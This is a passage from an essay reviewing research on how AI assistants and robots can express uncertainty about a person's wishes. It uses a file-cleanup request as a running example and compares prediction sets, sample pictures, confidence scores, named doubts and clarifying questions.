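Combining lists weakens the promise further. Suppose a request leaves unclear which projects are old and what to do with them, and the assistant makes a 90% list for each question. If the misses are independent, both lists contain the right answer only 81% of the time. A similar calculation applies to the experimental hurricane cone. If forecasters set each half-width of an ellipse at the 90th percentile of the error in that direction, and the two errors were independent and followed bell curves, the ellipse would contain the storm's centre only about 74% of the time. Whether the cone reaches 90% depends on how forecasters combine the two errors.

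The most serious gap for an overseer is that the list doesn't reflect how bad a mistake would be. Suppose the assistant is 90% sure that the owner wants everything deleted. With a cut-off of 0.25, deletion is the only option on the list, so an assistant that follows the robots' rule would delete everything without asking. But deleting without asking is the better choice only when the assistant is more than 99.4% sure. A list with 99.4% coverage needs at least 166 past requests, because with fewer, no figure is low enough to serve as the cut-off and the list has to include every option. Even then, 99.4% would be an average over all requests, not the rate for deletion requests.

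If people read a prediction set as they read the hurricane cone, about half will think it contains every possibility. An office manager who sees "archive, or delete the drafts" may never consider that the owner wanted something else. This is an extrapolation, since no hurricane study tested lists of wishes, but the mistake is even easier to make with a list because a map shows the land outside the cone, while a list doesn't show what it leaves out.

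### Several results side by side

The counterpart of an ensemble is a set of sample results, such as ten versions of the folder, each based on a different guess about what the owner wants. Sample results can show that the guesses are split. An owner who sees six versions with the folder archived and three with the drafts removed won't assume that the most likely wish is halfway between the two.

In *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a tool that merges similar words from different language model outputs into a branching diagram, with each output as a path through it. They compared the diagram with a plain scrolling list in three online experiments. When people judged which of two sets of outputs was more varied, they were right 12 percentage points more often with the diagram. The list was better by about 6 points for answering detailed questions about 20 outputs from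 one prompt, such as which name appeared most often, and by 10 points for picking out specific differences between the outputs of two prompts.

This suggests giving an overseer a summary for judging how unsure the assistant is, and the separate results for checking what would happen to particular files. A merged diagram can mislead because some routes through it join the start of one output to the end of another and match no real output. Reif and colleagues therefore draw each real output as a continuous line. With the project files, merging "move the folder to the archive and keep everything" with "leave the folder here and delete the drafts" could suggest archiving the folder without its drafts, which the assistant never considered.

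The samples also have to reflect the assistant's uncertainty about what the owner wants. Running the assistant ten times and showing the results may not do this, because language models often repeat themselves. Reif and colleagues found that a model asked to name a Greek god kept answering Zeus, even at settings meant to increase variety. Ten runs on the project files could likewise produce ten archived folders when the assistant is only 60% confident that the owner wants archiving. The owner would then mistake the repetition for certainty about their wishes. To avoid this, the assistant has to list the owner's possible wishes first and then produce a result for each.

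Random samples can mislead even when the assistant's probabilities are right. If a folder with everything deleted has a 10% probability, there is a 35% chance that ten samples won't include one, and a 12% chance that 20 won't. The assistant should therefore choose ten samples in proportion to its probabilities, as a quantile dotplot does, showing the three possibilities six, three and one times. A disaster with a 1% probability is too rare to include among ten pictures, so the assistant has to mention it separately.

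The error with the oil rigs probably happens here too. Suppose the assistant isn't sure which files count as drafts, and by chance "Budget v2" is missing from two of the ten samples and "Site plan v2" from only one. The owner, who cares about the budget, may conclude that it is more at risk, although both files are equally likely to be deleted. A picture of a completely empty folder could have the same effect, because it is more alarming than the other nine. The owner might reject a sensible plan because of it, or spend ten minutes explaining that the assistant shouldn't delete everything. None of the studies of model outputs tested this, but the effect on the students was so strong that a designer should expect something similar.

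Chen, Gomaa and colleagues (2026) tested pictures of what a person might mean. In their study, 24 people changed a shape in virtual reality by speaking to a language model, until the shape matched a target. The commands were often ambiguous because nobody had told participants which properties they could change. For example, when the shape was a ring, "Make it bigger" could refer to the whole ring or to the thickness of its tube. The system guessed in one condition, could ask a question in another, and could ask a question and show previews of the possible edits in a third. When people pointed at a preview, the new shape appeared over the old one.

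People averaged 12.3 rounds of conversation when the system guessed, 14.3 when it could only ask, and 8.2 when it could ask and show previews. Fifteen of the 24 found the previews more helpful than the questions, and six preferred the questions. The wording of the questions may explain part of the difference. A question about the "major radius or the minor radius" is hard to answer for someone who doesn't know the terms, while a preview shows what each would do. A preview might also help an owner who isn't sure what the assistant means by "archive".

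The previews did not significantly improve the best match that people reached, although Chen and colleagues warn that their sample was too small to rule out a difference. They also never tested previews without questions. Everyone in the experiment could see the target and compare each preview with it. The owner of the files has a similar target in mind, but an office manager who doesn't know what the owner wants has nothing to compare the previews with, so they would only show the manager what is at stake.

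Robotics researchers also show people pairs of robot motions, but they do so in order to ask which one the person prefers.

### Pictures compared with numbers

Few studies have directly compared pictures with numbers for showing an AI system's uncertainty. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* (Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt, 2026), 104 people played customer service staff and matched emails to prewritten replies. A simulated AI ranked eight possible replies to each email. Half of the participants saw a score beside each reply, such as 0.57, and the other half saw a green, yellow or red traffic light.

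The AI's top choice was right for eight of the ten emails. For the sixth and ninth, the right reply was in second place.

| Email | Scores of the top two replies | Lights of the top two replies | Correct with scores | Correct with lights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sixth | 0.50 and 0.24 | Yellow and red | 96% | 84% |
| Ninth | 0.57 and 0.43 | Yellow and yellow | 66% | 88% |

Markus and colleagues suggest that the red light on the sixth email discouraged people from choosing the right reply. On the ninth, two yellow lights indicated that the AI couldn't choose, so people had to decide for themselves, while the scores still showed which reply ranked highest. A traffic light divides the scores into bands, so, like the edge of the cone, it can make similar cases look very different or different cases look the same.

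Two emails of this kind are too few to show which format is better in general. The emails also differed in difficulty, and everyone saw them in the same order. On the fourth email, people with scores did better even though the AI was right, and the researchers couldn't explain why. The lights also didn't make the task feel easier.

The ninth email suggests a simple improvement to either format. If two readings of a request are almost equally likely, the assistant should say so, because many people will pick the higher number even when the difference is small. For the project files, 0.60 and 0.30 are far enough apart to make a ranking fair, but colouring one green and the other red would be a disservice to the owner.

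### The project files in pictures

An assistant expressing its belief as a boundary might say, "I think you want either these files archived or only the drafts deleted. In about one request in ten, the person wants something that isn't on my list." The second sentence is meant to stop the owner from reading the list as complete. It won't always work, judging by how many of the students used the edge of the cone to decide whether to evacuate, even after similar instructions.

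The list gives the office manager less information than the percentages did. A manager who treats the two readings as equally likely expects archiving to lose 5 minutes. That is close to the actual 4.5, but only because two mistakes nearly cancel out. The manager forgets that the owner might want everything deleted, which makes archiving look better than it is, and overestimates the chance that the owner wants only the drafts deleted, which makes it look worse.

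As an ensemble, the belief becomes ten small pictures.

| Number of pictures | Project folder | Archive |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Empty | All the files |
| 3 | Final versions only | Empty |
| 1 | Empty | Empty |

The pictures have to include the archive. In a picture of the project folder alone, archiving the files would look exactly like deleting them, and confusing the two could take the owner more than eight hours to put right. It is also better to show all ten pictures, even though six are identical and so are another three. Merging the duplicates would leave only three pictures, so the alarming one would take up a third of the display instead of a tenth.

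The owner could also mistake the pictures for a plan, or for changes the assistant has already made. A caption can prevent this: "I haven't changed anything yet. These are ten guesses at what you meant." An owner who wants only the drafts deleted can point to one of those three pictures. They may also notice that it still contains a draft or is missing a file they need, which a percentage would not have shown.

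Like the percentages, the pictures don't show how bad a mistake would be. If the assistant were 90% sure that the owner wanted everything deleted, nine of the ten would be empty, and the assistant would have to write underneath that the files would take a day to rebuild.

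## The case for saying which point is unclear and why

The owner of the project files could settle the assistant's doubt in a few seconds if they knew that it came from the words "clear out". They can't learn the source of the doubt from a percentage, and they could look through ten pictures of folders without working it out. The assistant could name the doubtful point and give the evidence behind its guess.

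A single confidence figure is least informative when a request has more than one unclear part. Suppose one assistant is 75% sure which projects count as old and 80% sure what to do with them. If the two doubts are independent, it is 60% sure of its whole plan. Another assistant knows exactly which projects are old but is only 60% sure what to do with them. Both would report 60%. If the owner then said which projects count as old, the first assistant's confidence would rise to 80%, while the second's would stay at 60%.

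An and colleagues want home assistants to replace "I am 72% confident" with statements about evidence. An assistant might say that the resident accepted the same suggestion on the last three workdays, that it has never observed what they prefer when guests are present, or that it is relying mostly on other users. The resident could then reply "not true for me" or "only when I am alone". A resident who was ill on those three workdays can see from the first statement, but not from the percentage, why the guess is wrong.

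This vision paper sets out an idea and reports no experiment, but it cites research on predicting how road users move. The researchers traced a prediction's uncertainty to inputs such as the road layout or a driver's past behaviour, so a system can at least sometimes identify the source of its uncertainty.

People who use chatbots ask for something similar. Many participants in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) liked confidence indicators but thought they were not enough on their own. One took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked its answer. Participants in *U-Lens* (2026) wanted to know why a particular passage deserved a second look, though they didn't want all the information about uncertainty at once. But giving people what they ask for may not improve their decisions, so the proposal needs better evidence than their requests.

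### How a robot can find the neglected point

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a robot that learns to carry a cup of coffee across a table. A person guides the robot's arm through the motion several times, keeping the cup upright each time but passing a laptop at varying distances. The person may not care about the laptop, or may have been too busy with the cup to think about it.

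The demonstrations can't settle this. Merker and colleagues assume that the probability of a person demonstrating a particular motion is proportional to

exp(Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ)

Each φ measures one *feature* of the motion, such as its distance from the laptop. θ is how much the person cares about that feature, and β is how consistently their demonstrations reflect it. The formula contains only the product of θ and β. Someone who cares about the laptop (θ = 1) but paid it no attention (β = 0) therefore behaves just like someone who paid attention (β = 1) but doesn't care (θ = 0). The usual learning methods assume the person doesn't care, so the robot carries coffee too close to the laptop.

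The robot starts with a list of features, and a language model removes those that a typical person would consider unimportant for the task. The robot then measures how much each remaining feature varies between demonstrations. A large spread for one feature may be normal for another, so the researchers simulate demonstrators who attend to different combinations of features and record the spread in each case. Suppose the observed spread in distance from the laptop is five times as likely if the person neglected the laptop as if they attended to it. If neglect and attention seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance that they neglected it is 5/6, about 83%. The robot compares every possible set of neglected features, 16 sets for a list of four, and picks the most probable.

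The robot then tells the person, "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for new demonstrations. If the person now keeps a steady distance, they care about the laptop and had neglected it in the earlier demonstrations. If the distance still varies, they probably don't mind. The robot combines both sets, using the new demonstrations for the laptop and the old ones for everything else.

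An assistant could do the same with files. If the owner has always kept contracts but has archived projects anywhere from 4 to 20 months after they ended, the assistant could say that it doesn't know whether a project's age matters.

Merker and colleagues first tested the method on simulated people. These people gave ten demonstrations that ignored one or two of four features, then up to five more that addressed whatever the robot had asked about. When one feature had been ignored, the robot learned better from the method's requests than from requests about randomly chosen features, and it did almost as well as a version that was given the right feature from the start. When two had been ignored, the method's requests still worked better than random ones, by an amount that depended on the pair.

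The method looks for features that people neglect, but neglecting a feature isn't always harmful. When the simulated people ignored the arm's height above the table, the robot scored well before asking anything, because attending to the other three features happened to produce good heights. An assistant that follows this method could interrupt its owner about something that varies a lot but hardly matters.

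### The test with a real arm

Twelve people then taught a real robot arm to carry a mug. In one condition the robot only asked for demonstrations. In another it first showed how it would move, and in the third it named the neglected feature. Each person worked under all three conditions on two tasks. The robot had learned too little about keeping away from people in one task and from the laptop in the other.

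The score in the table measures how good the robot's chosen motions were, on a scale where the best and worst available motions differ by 1. The other columns count what people said they had emphasised in each of the 24 person-task pairings.

| Before asking, the robot | Change in score | Emphasised the neglected feature | Emphasised only that feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said nothing more | −0.018 | 20 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
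| Showed how it would move | −0.016 | 15 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| Named the feature | +0.021 | 23 of 24 | 12 of 24 |

Naming the feature was the only approach that improved what the robot learned, and the improvement was small. In *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction*, Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues (2023) use the term "implicit communication" for a robot letting people infer what it has learned from its behaviour or its choice of questions. Here, people who watched the robot move often failed to make that inference, and in 9 of the 24 cases they missed the neglected feature altogether.

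The gain also depended on how the robot used the new demonstrations. When it gave them no special weight for the named feature, the score fell by 0.017, about as much as in the other two conditions. When the researchers applied the special weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant, although twelve people are too few to rule out a difference. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from linking the person's response to a specific feature. Similarly, an assistant that writes "I'm not sure what counts as old" can interpret the owner's reply of "a year", which might be unclear if the assistant had written only "I'm 60% sure".

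The study's design made the test easy in two ways. The robot always named the right feature, which a real system won't always do. The researchers also told all participants at the start to care about all four features, so nobody was indifferent to the laptop, and the study couldn't show whether the method can distinguish indifference from neglect.

Naming the feature didn't significantly reduce people's workload, and they didn't clearly prefer it. Five people liked it best, five preferred to watch the robot move first, and two preferred the plain request. One person who liked the naming said it saved them from "trying to do several things at once". Some who preferred watching found it easier to correct an actual motion than to respond to a description.

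The robot's sentence was also less clear than it looks. According to an appendix in the longer version of *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), some people took uncertainty about "distance to the laptop" as a request to show a safe working distance, and moved closer to the laptop than they otherwise would have. Others thought they should stay as far away as possible, so the two groups taught the robot opposite things. People also became less consistent about features the robot hadn't mentioned, partly because the instructions told them to concentrate on what it didn't understand. Similarly, an owner who hears only about the meaning of "old" may stop thinking about whether the drafts should go.

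### How much to explain

An assistant with many doubts could list them all, along with everything it believes about the owner's wishes. *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (Sanneman and Shah, 2022) compared ways of explaining a robot's reward function to people. The most direct is to state the weights, so in the office-supplies example the robot would say that it values a paperclip at 0.8 and a staple at 0.2. Another is to show examples of what the robot would do and let people infer the weights. A third is to give an abstraction, which merges several features into a broader one, such as "keep away from fragile things" for a laptop, a bowl and a vase.

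*Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021), an earlier paper from this line of research, argues that people can teach a robot more efficiently if they understand what it doesn't know about their wishes. In the 2022 experiments, direct statements were effective however many features the reward function had, and abstractions were the next most effective method. But people understood less and found the work harder as the number of features grew, and complete or nearly complete information was also associated with a higher workload. In the most complex settings, abstractions were associated with a lower workload and better ratings.

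In further experiments for the doctoral thesis *Transparent Value Alignment*, Sanneman (2023) found the same trade-off between complete information and workload. Some of these experiments also varied how many tasks people had to do at once. An abstraction also has to suit its reader. For example, "I'm not sure how tidy you like things" may make sense to the owner of the files but not to an office manager.

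These experiments tested whether people could learn a robot's objectives. An owner already knows what they want and only has to spot where the assistant has misunderstood it. That should be easier, so an owner might cope with more detail than these results suggest. But that doesn't justify sending them twelve doubts. The assistant could mention the one or two that affect what it does next and keep the rest in a list the owner can open.

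Sanneman also found that agreement between a person and a robot has two parts: whether they care about the same features to the same degree, and whether they would act in the same way. An owner might accept everything the assistant says about its criteria and still be surprised by the folder it produces, so when the assistant says it is unsure, it should also say what would happen under each answer.

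In *Agentic Path Maps*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with a teacher who asks an AI agent for the price of aquarium tickets for 50 children and 6 adults. The teacher checks the price against the website and approves the purchase. At the entrance they have to pay a surcharge because the agent assumed all the children lived in the state. The agent could have listed that assumption, but the teacher would still have had to realise that non-residents pay more.

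In a study of 48 people, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested the value of showing alternative analyses. Each person gave their view on a question about some data, saw one or more analyses by an AI agent, and gave their view again. Those who saw a single analysis, chosen for its extreme result, moved too far towards it. Those who also saw analyses based on other reasonable choices moved less. When the researchers asked what to try next, people seldom thought of a specific alternative. Showing nine analyses added little to showing three.

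For the project files, "I assumed that 'old' means more than a year" is therefore weaker than "I assumed that 'old' means more than a year. If you meant six months, I'd archive the Harbour project too," because the second version names a project that the owner may still be working on.

### Whether reasons improve decisions

An and colleagues acknowledge that giving reasons can make people rely more on wrong suggestions. In an experiment reported in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people got 37.0% of a difficult task right on their own, 49.8% after seeing an AI's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation of it. Their confidence rose during the experiment, but the explanations did not improve their accuracy.

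Explanations usually argue for the AI's answer, but explaining the reasons for doubt might work better. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of explanation on 208 people who were checking factual claims. Everyone saw the AI's verdict and its certainty as a percentage, and could open the two documents these were based on. One group also read why the AI was more or less certain, for instance because the documents contradicted each other. Another group read an argument for the verdict, and the third got no explanation. People then chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

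*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) offers a nearly direct comparison between a number alone and a number with reasons for doubt. It reports people's average confidence in their decisions on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Reasons for the AI's certainty | Argument for the verdict | Percentage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 5.78 | 5.70 | 5.78 |
| Claims the AI got wrong | 5.76 | 5.59 | 5.70 |

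The kind of explanation made no significant difference to people's confidence or to how much they said they relied on the AI. High confidence on the claims the AI got wrong isn't necessarily a bad sign, since some people were confident that the claim needed more research. Still, the figures don't support the idea that reasons for doubt make people more cautious.

People named the documents containing the evidence as their most useful source of information, whether or not they saw an explanation and whether the AI was right or wrong. Those who had an explanation used the documents less, but went back to them when the explanation seemed inadequate. In early trials, people had often concentrated on the documents and ignored the AI's verdict and explanation, so the researchers redesigned the task to draw attention back to the AI.

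An assistant's evidence about what a person wants is mostly what that person did before. The assistant could list the three archived projects, with dates, instead of writing "you usually archive finished projects". The person may then remember that a colleague archived two of them. The list should come from a log, because a language model can write a convincing reason that had nothing to do with its guess.

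### Doubts the system misses

The proposal depends on the assistant noticing its doubt. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts AI research agents' responses to vague requests into three groups: some ask a question, some state an assumption and carry on, and some show no sign of noticing that anything was missing. In the third case, the answer states no doubts, so to the user it looks the same as an answer to a clear request.

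The robot's method can miss a doubt because it only flags features on its list. If nobody listed the cat asleep on the table, the robot will never mention the cat. The language model that shortens the list makes this worse for people with unusual wishes. Merker and colleagues told it to keep a feature only if a typical person would expect a clearly bad outcome from ignoring it, and to drop unclear cases. They counted the apple on the table as irrelevant, so a person who cared about the apple would have to bring it up.

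The method also treats consistency as a sign that the person cares. If the laptop was in the same far corner during every demonstration, its distance from the arm may have varied little, and the robot could conclude that the person cared about that distance. Similarly, an owner who has always archived projects after exactly a year may have done so only because their calendar reminds them every January. An assistant that mistakes this pattern for a firm rule won't tell the owner it is unsure, because it won't have any doubt.

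Even a doubt that the assistant has noticed is hard to convey if the person doesn't recognise the feature it concerns. "Distance to the laptop" is easy to understand, but many systems learn their own internal features that may have no everyday names. Someone then has to translate them, and a neat translation may leave out the part that matters.

A statement such as "I've never seen how you tidy up a finished project" avoids some of these problems. The assistant can write it whenever its log contains no example of this, even if it doesn't know which wish it has overlooked. The owner then knows to be careful with the whole plan, but not what to look for.

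### The project files, point by point

The assistant could write, "I'm not sure what you meant by 'clear out'. You might want the files moved to the archive, only the drafts deleted, or everything deleted. I'm leaning towards the archive because six of the ten other people who gave me a similar instruction wanted that, but I've never seen how you tidy up a finished project. I haven't changed anything yet."

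The owner can answer in one word, such as "archive". They can also object to the evidence, perhaps because the other ten people were accountants who have to keep everything. That correction would also help with later requests, whereas the one-word answer might settle only this one.

An office manager who remembers that the owner never throws away drafts can use the message to rule out both kinds of deletion and let the assistant archive the files without calling the owner. A list of percentages covers the same three wishes, but a manager who sees only the percentages may assume they already reflect the owner's habits and not mention them.

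A manager who knows nothing about the owner still needs the figures. The message includes a number only for the archive. This has the same drawback as giving a score for only the top answer, so the assistant should also say how the other four people were divided.

When the assistant is 90% sure that the owner wants everything deleted, whether a backup exists may be more important to mention than the meaning of "clear out". Being 90% sure is enough to act on if there is a good backup, but far too little if there is none. The assistant should therefore look for a backup before it writes to anybody. If it can't find out whether there is one, it should say so: "I think you want everything deleted, but I don't know whether these files have a backup. Without one, they'd take a day to rebuild."

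## The case for asking a question

The assistant could write, "Do you want the old project files archived, only the drafts deleted, or everything deleted?" The owner knows the answer, and the assistant can proceed once it has a reply. If the assistant instead expressed its doubt as a percentage, a phrase or a picture, the owner would have to notice the doubt and decide to write back. With a question, the assistant shows that it is unsure and also requests the information it needs. Unlike a weather forecaster who is unsure about tomorrow, an assistant that is unsure about someone's wishes can usually ask someone who knows.

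Asking also depends less on accurate estimates than reporting a probability does. If the assistant reports a 60% chance that the owner wants archiving when a better estimate would be 30%, anyone who relies on that number will be misled. If it asks instead, the owner's answer is as useful as it would have been with a better estimate. The assistant still has to notice that there is something to ask about and include the right option among those it offers.

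Questions don't always help, though. In a virtual-reality study by Chen and colleagues, people needed more rounds of conversation when the system could only ask questions than when it guessed. So the case for asking depends partly on whether developers can build systems that choose questions worth answering.

### Training a model to ask

To reward a system for good questions, a developer has to know what the person left out of the request, and ordinary conversations contain no record of that. Pranav M R and colleagues solved this by starting with complete requests and removing details. They had a language model split long descriptions of photographs into 20 to 45 separate details each, with a yes-or-no check for each detail. They then hid 1 to 15 of the details, choosing important ones more often, and had a model rewrite the rest as a short request for a picture.

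One of these requests is for a picture of a yellow, diamond-shaped caution sign on a tall pole, with two birds on a light pole nearby. It leaves out eight details, including the black horse and buggy on the sign, the blue sky and a tree. The assistant can ask questions of a simulated user, a language model that has the full description and is instructed not to volunteer anything. The assistant then writes its own description of the picture, and another model checks it for the eight details.

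The reward is the share of hidden details that the final description contains, so recovering six out of eight gives a reward of 0.75. During training, the assistant made 32 attempts at each request. Training made it more likely to repeat its behavior from attempts that scored above the average for that request, and less likely to repeat its behavior from those that scored below. This comparison removes much of the credit for lucky or obvious guesses. If the assistant would assume a blue sky without asking, it gets that detail right in most of its 32 attempts, which raises the average and gives no particular question an advantage.

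The assistant was Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download. The table shows the share of hidden details it recovered on new requests, with a simulated user who answered every question.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 14.8% | 13.6% |
| One question for each hidden detail | 27.7% | 78.2% |

Training made the assistant better at asking questions but no better at guessing, and it was less successful at teaching the assistant when to stop asking. When the trained assistant could decide how many questions to ask, it usually asked too few and recovered less than it did with one question per hidden detail. The untrained model rarely asked anything when it had the choice. The researchers also trained a version with simulated users who could lose patience and stop answering, hoping it would learn to ask its best questions first. With impatient users, this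 version did no better than the one trained on patient users.

They then ran a preregistered study (they published their plan before collecting the data) of 456 sessions with 76 people. In each session, a person looked at a photograph, wrote a request for a picture like it, and answered up to 15 questions, stopping whenever they liked. The system then generated one picture. Each person did three sessions with the trained assistant and three with the untrained one. Both assistants asked a question at every turn, so the study tested their choice of questions, not whether they would choose to ask one.

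| Average per session | Untrained assistant | Trained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Length of session | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Words in questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Gain in the picture's similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

The last row compares the final picture with one generated from the person's original request. Another AI model scores similarity, with 1 as a perfect match. The trained assistant produced nearly twice the gain, with fewer questions and in less time. Its advantage was clearest among people who answered three to five questions and was not significant among those who answered one or none, which fits the idea that the questions caused it. But it is hard to say what a gain of 0.016 means to a person, and Pranav M R and colleagues acknowledge that a higher score doesn't show that anyone was more satisfied.

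The untrained assistant often asked about something narrow, such as whether a ray of sunlight was hitting a piece of framed calligraphy, while the trained one tended to ask broader questions, such as what the background should include. People wrote longer replies to the broad questions, so they answered fewer questions.

An overseer learns little about an assistant's beliefs from a broad question. Someone who hears the question about the sunlight can tell what the assistant has in mind, even if the guess is silly, but an assistant with any belief at all could ask what to include. The training rewarded the assistant only for the information it received, so it did not discourage questions that leave the person unaware of what the assistant believes.

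The reward also counted every hidden detail equally, so the tree was worth as much as the horse and buggy. This mattered little for the pictures, where weighting details by importance ranked the assistants in the same order. With the project files, wrongly deleting everything would lose far more time than any other mistake. To get an assistant to ask good questions about files, a developer would have to reward it for the losses it avoids.

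People in the study could look at the photograph the whole time, so they could answer almost any question about it. An owner who has never thought about what should happen to the drafts may not have an answer when asked. Pranav M R and colleagues say further experiments are needed with people whose wishes are uncertain or still changing.

### What people infer from a question

People also learn about a system from what it asks, and sometimes they learn the wrong thing. In *Here's What I've Learned*, Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021) give the example of a robot arm learning to put away dishes. The robot shows the person two motions and asks which is better. The person wants the robot to stack the dishes and to carry them close to the table so they won't break if they fall. The robot has learned from earlier answers where to stack the dishes, but not how high to carry them.

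The most informative question shows one motion that stays low and stacks the dishes, and another that stays high and so never stacks them. The robot learns from the person's choice whether to stay low or high. But the person has just seen one of the robot's two suggestions fail to stack the dishes, and will probably conclude that it doesn't know about stacking either. They may then spend time teaching it something it has already learned.

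To avoid this, the robot needs a compact description of what it has learned. Habibian and colleagues use a mean and a spread. For each set of preferences the robot considers possible, it works out the best motion and measures that motion's features, such as height. The mean of each feature describes what the robot would do on average, and the spread (the standard deviation) describes how unsure it is. In their example, the distance between the dishes and the stack has a mean and spread of 0, because the robot is certain that it should stack them. The height has a mean of 0.5 and a spread of 0.3.

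They assume that people read a question in the same way, by looking at the average of the motions on show and at how much the motions differ. In their model, the probability that a person would expect a particular question from a robot with mean μ and spread σ is proportional to

exp(−‖(μ_Q, σ_Q) − (μ, σ)‖²)

Here μ_Q and σ_Q are the mean and spread of the features in the motions shown. The double bars stand for the distance between the two descriptions, so the exponent is the negative sum of the squared differences. The smaller that sum, the better the question matches what the robot has learned.

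Suppose the low motion has a height of 0.2, and the high one has a height of 0.8 but leaves the dishes 0.6 away from the stack. Suppose also that the high motion could be replaced with one that starts high but comes down to stack the dishes, with an average height of 0.7.

| The low motion appears beside | Distance from stack: mean, spread | Height: mean, spread | Sum of squared differences |
|---|---|---|---|
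| A motion that stays high and doesn't stack | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.5, 0.3 | 0.18 |
| A motion that starts high, then stacks | 0, 0 | 0.45, 0.25 | 0.005 |

The two motions in the second question differ slightly less in height, so the robot may learn a little less from the answer. But both motions stack the dishes, so the person has no reason to think the robot is unsure whether to stack them.

The robot chooses between such questions by looking for the one with the highest value of

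I + λB

I is how much the robot expects the answer to reduce the entropy of its belief. B is the probability that a person who has seen this question and the last few would assign to what the robot has actually learned. The designer sets λ. When λ is zero, the robot considers only what it will learn, and when λ is very high, it considers only what the person will learn. As the robot learns more, I shrinks and the questions turn into demonstrations of what it knows. Because I is based on entropy, this method ignores how bad the possible mistakes are. A designer could account for this by replacing I with the value of information.

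In simulations, people learned no more about a robot's progress when it considered only the quantity I than when it asked random questions. However, the simulated people drew conclusions using the researchers' own formula, so experiments with real people are better evidence.

In an online survey, 50 people watched videos of a robot's questions and rated how well it understood each of three preferences. The robot had chosen its questions only to show what it knew. People correctly judged it to be less sure about the preferences it was unsure of. In another survey, 50 people understood questions that varied two uncertain features at once about as well as questions that varied one at a time.

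Habibian and colleagues then had ten people teach a real robot arm three tasks, once with questions chosen only for information and once with questions chosen by the combined formula. Participants found the combined questions easier to answer and more revealing, and saw no significant difference in how well the robot had learned.

A follow-up study with ten other people had two tests. In the first, the researchers secretly prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up. After twelve purely informative questions, people weren't sure whether the robot had learned anything, even though it had learned the other preferences. With the combined questions, they realised that it understood everything except which cup to use. In the second test, people taught the robot to stack dishes and could stop as soon as they thought it was ready. It had usually learned enough after two to four questions.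 People answered all twelve purely informative questions without ever feeling confident enough to stop, but they stopped after about six of the combined ones.

The studies were small, and the robot could communicate only by moving. An assistant that writes can add, "I know which projects you mean." But if it doesn't, the owner may still infer its doubts from the options it offers.

Some participants in the in-person studies also weren't sure how to answer when one motion got the height right and the other got the stacking right. The researchers had expected them to choose based on which mattered more to them. The researchers' working hypothesis is now that a robot can vary several things at once to show what it knows, but should vary only one when it needs information.

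### When people stop checking

A more serious objection concerns what happens after the person answers. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, ran an experiment with 180 people who used an AI assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a flat or planning a trip. Half got a recommendation straight away, while the other half first answered two questions about their preferences.

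Each decision had three parts, and each part combined a fixed requirement with a preference that the request didn't mention. When people chose a smart lock, for example, it had to be installed within a week, and the assistant might ask whether they wanted to install it themselves or have someone else do it. The study's software assembled recommendations from paragraphs that language models had written in advance. Each person saw one recommendation that met every requirement and two that each broke one requirement. If someone wanted to install the lock themselves, a faulty recommendation matched that preference but gave a two-week delivery time.

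Each person in the second group saw two faulty recommendations, one with a mistake in a part of the decision that a question had addressed and one with a mistake in the only part that no question had addressed. People could keep a recommendation as it was or ask for changes.

| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reading the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
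| Accepted unchanged, all recommendations | 46% | 60% |
| Accepted unchanged, no mistake | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted unchanged, one mistake | 39% | 52% |
| Accepted unchanged, mistake where a question had been asked | – | 60% |
| Accepted unchanged, mistake elsewhere | – | 43% |

People who had answered questions felt that the assistant understood them better (5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.9). They were more satisfied and felt less need to double-check. They accepted more of the good recommendations, but also more of the faulty ones, especially when the mistake was in something they had just discussed. When they asked for changes, they pointed out the mistake in 23% of the recommendations with this kind of mistake, compared with 37% of those with a mistake elsewhere.

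A developer who relied on user surveys could easily overlook this effect. People rated the questions as useful, few found them much effort to answer, and their general trust in the assistant was not significantly different from the other group's.

When the assistant asked questions first, people mostly became more willing to accept any recommendation, right or wrong. As a signal that a recommendation was right, acceptance had an AUROC of 0.61 without questions and 0.62 with them, so there is no sign overall that people became worse at telling good recommendations from bad ones. Some of the increase in acceptance was reasonable, because the recommendations made without questions followed randomly chosen preferences, which gave people more reason to ask for something else. Requests based on personal taste fell from 19% of recommendations to 11% when the assistant had asked first. However, where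 the mistake was in a part of the decision that a question had touched on, the AUROC was only 0.58.

The experiment also can't show whether questions do more harm than good overall, because two in three recommendations were faulty whether or not the assistant had asked anything. In real use, good questions should prevent some mistakes. At the acceptance rates in the table, if 20 of every 100 plans were faulty, people would accept about 8 of the faulty ones from an assistant that asked nothing. If asking questions reduced the faulty plans to 15, people would still accept about 8, and if it reduced them to 10, people would accept about 5. Questions therefore have to prevent more than a quarter of the mistakes before people accept fewer faulty plans. Questions about preferences can plausibly prevent that share of mistakes about preferences, but they don't prevent other mistakes, such as missing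 a deadline.

Zheng and colleagues suggest three remedies, none of which they tested. First, the assistant could list the requirements it has checked and the assumptions it is still making. They warn against just marking a topic as "covered", because that could make people check it even less. Second, the assistant could check its own work more thoroughly on the topics it asked about, since people are likely to check those less. Third, it could ask another question after making its recommendation, such as whether the proposed schedule meets the person's requirements. Because this takes effort, they would save it for the points where a mistake matters most.

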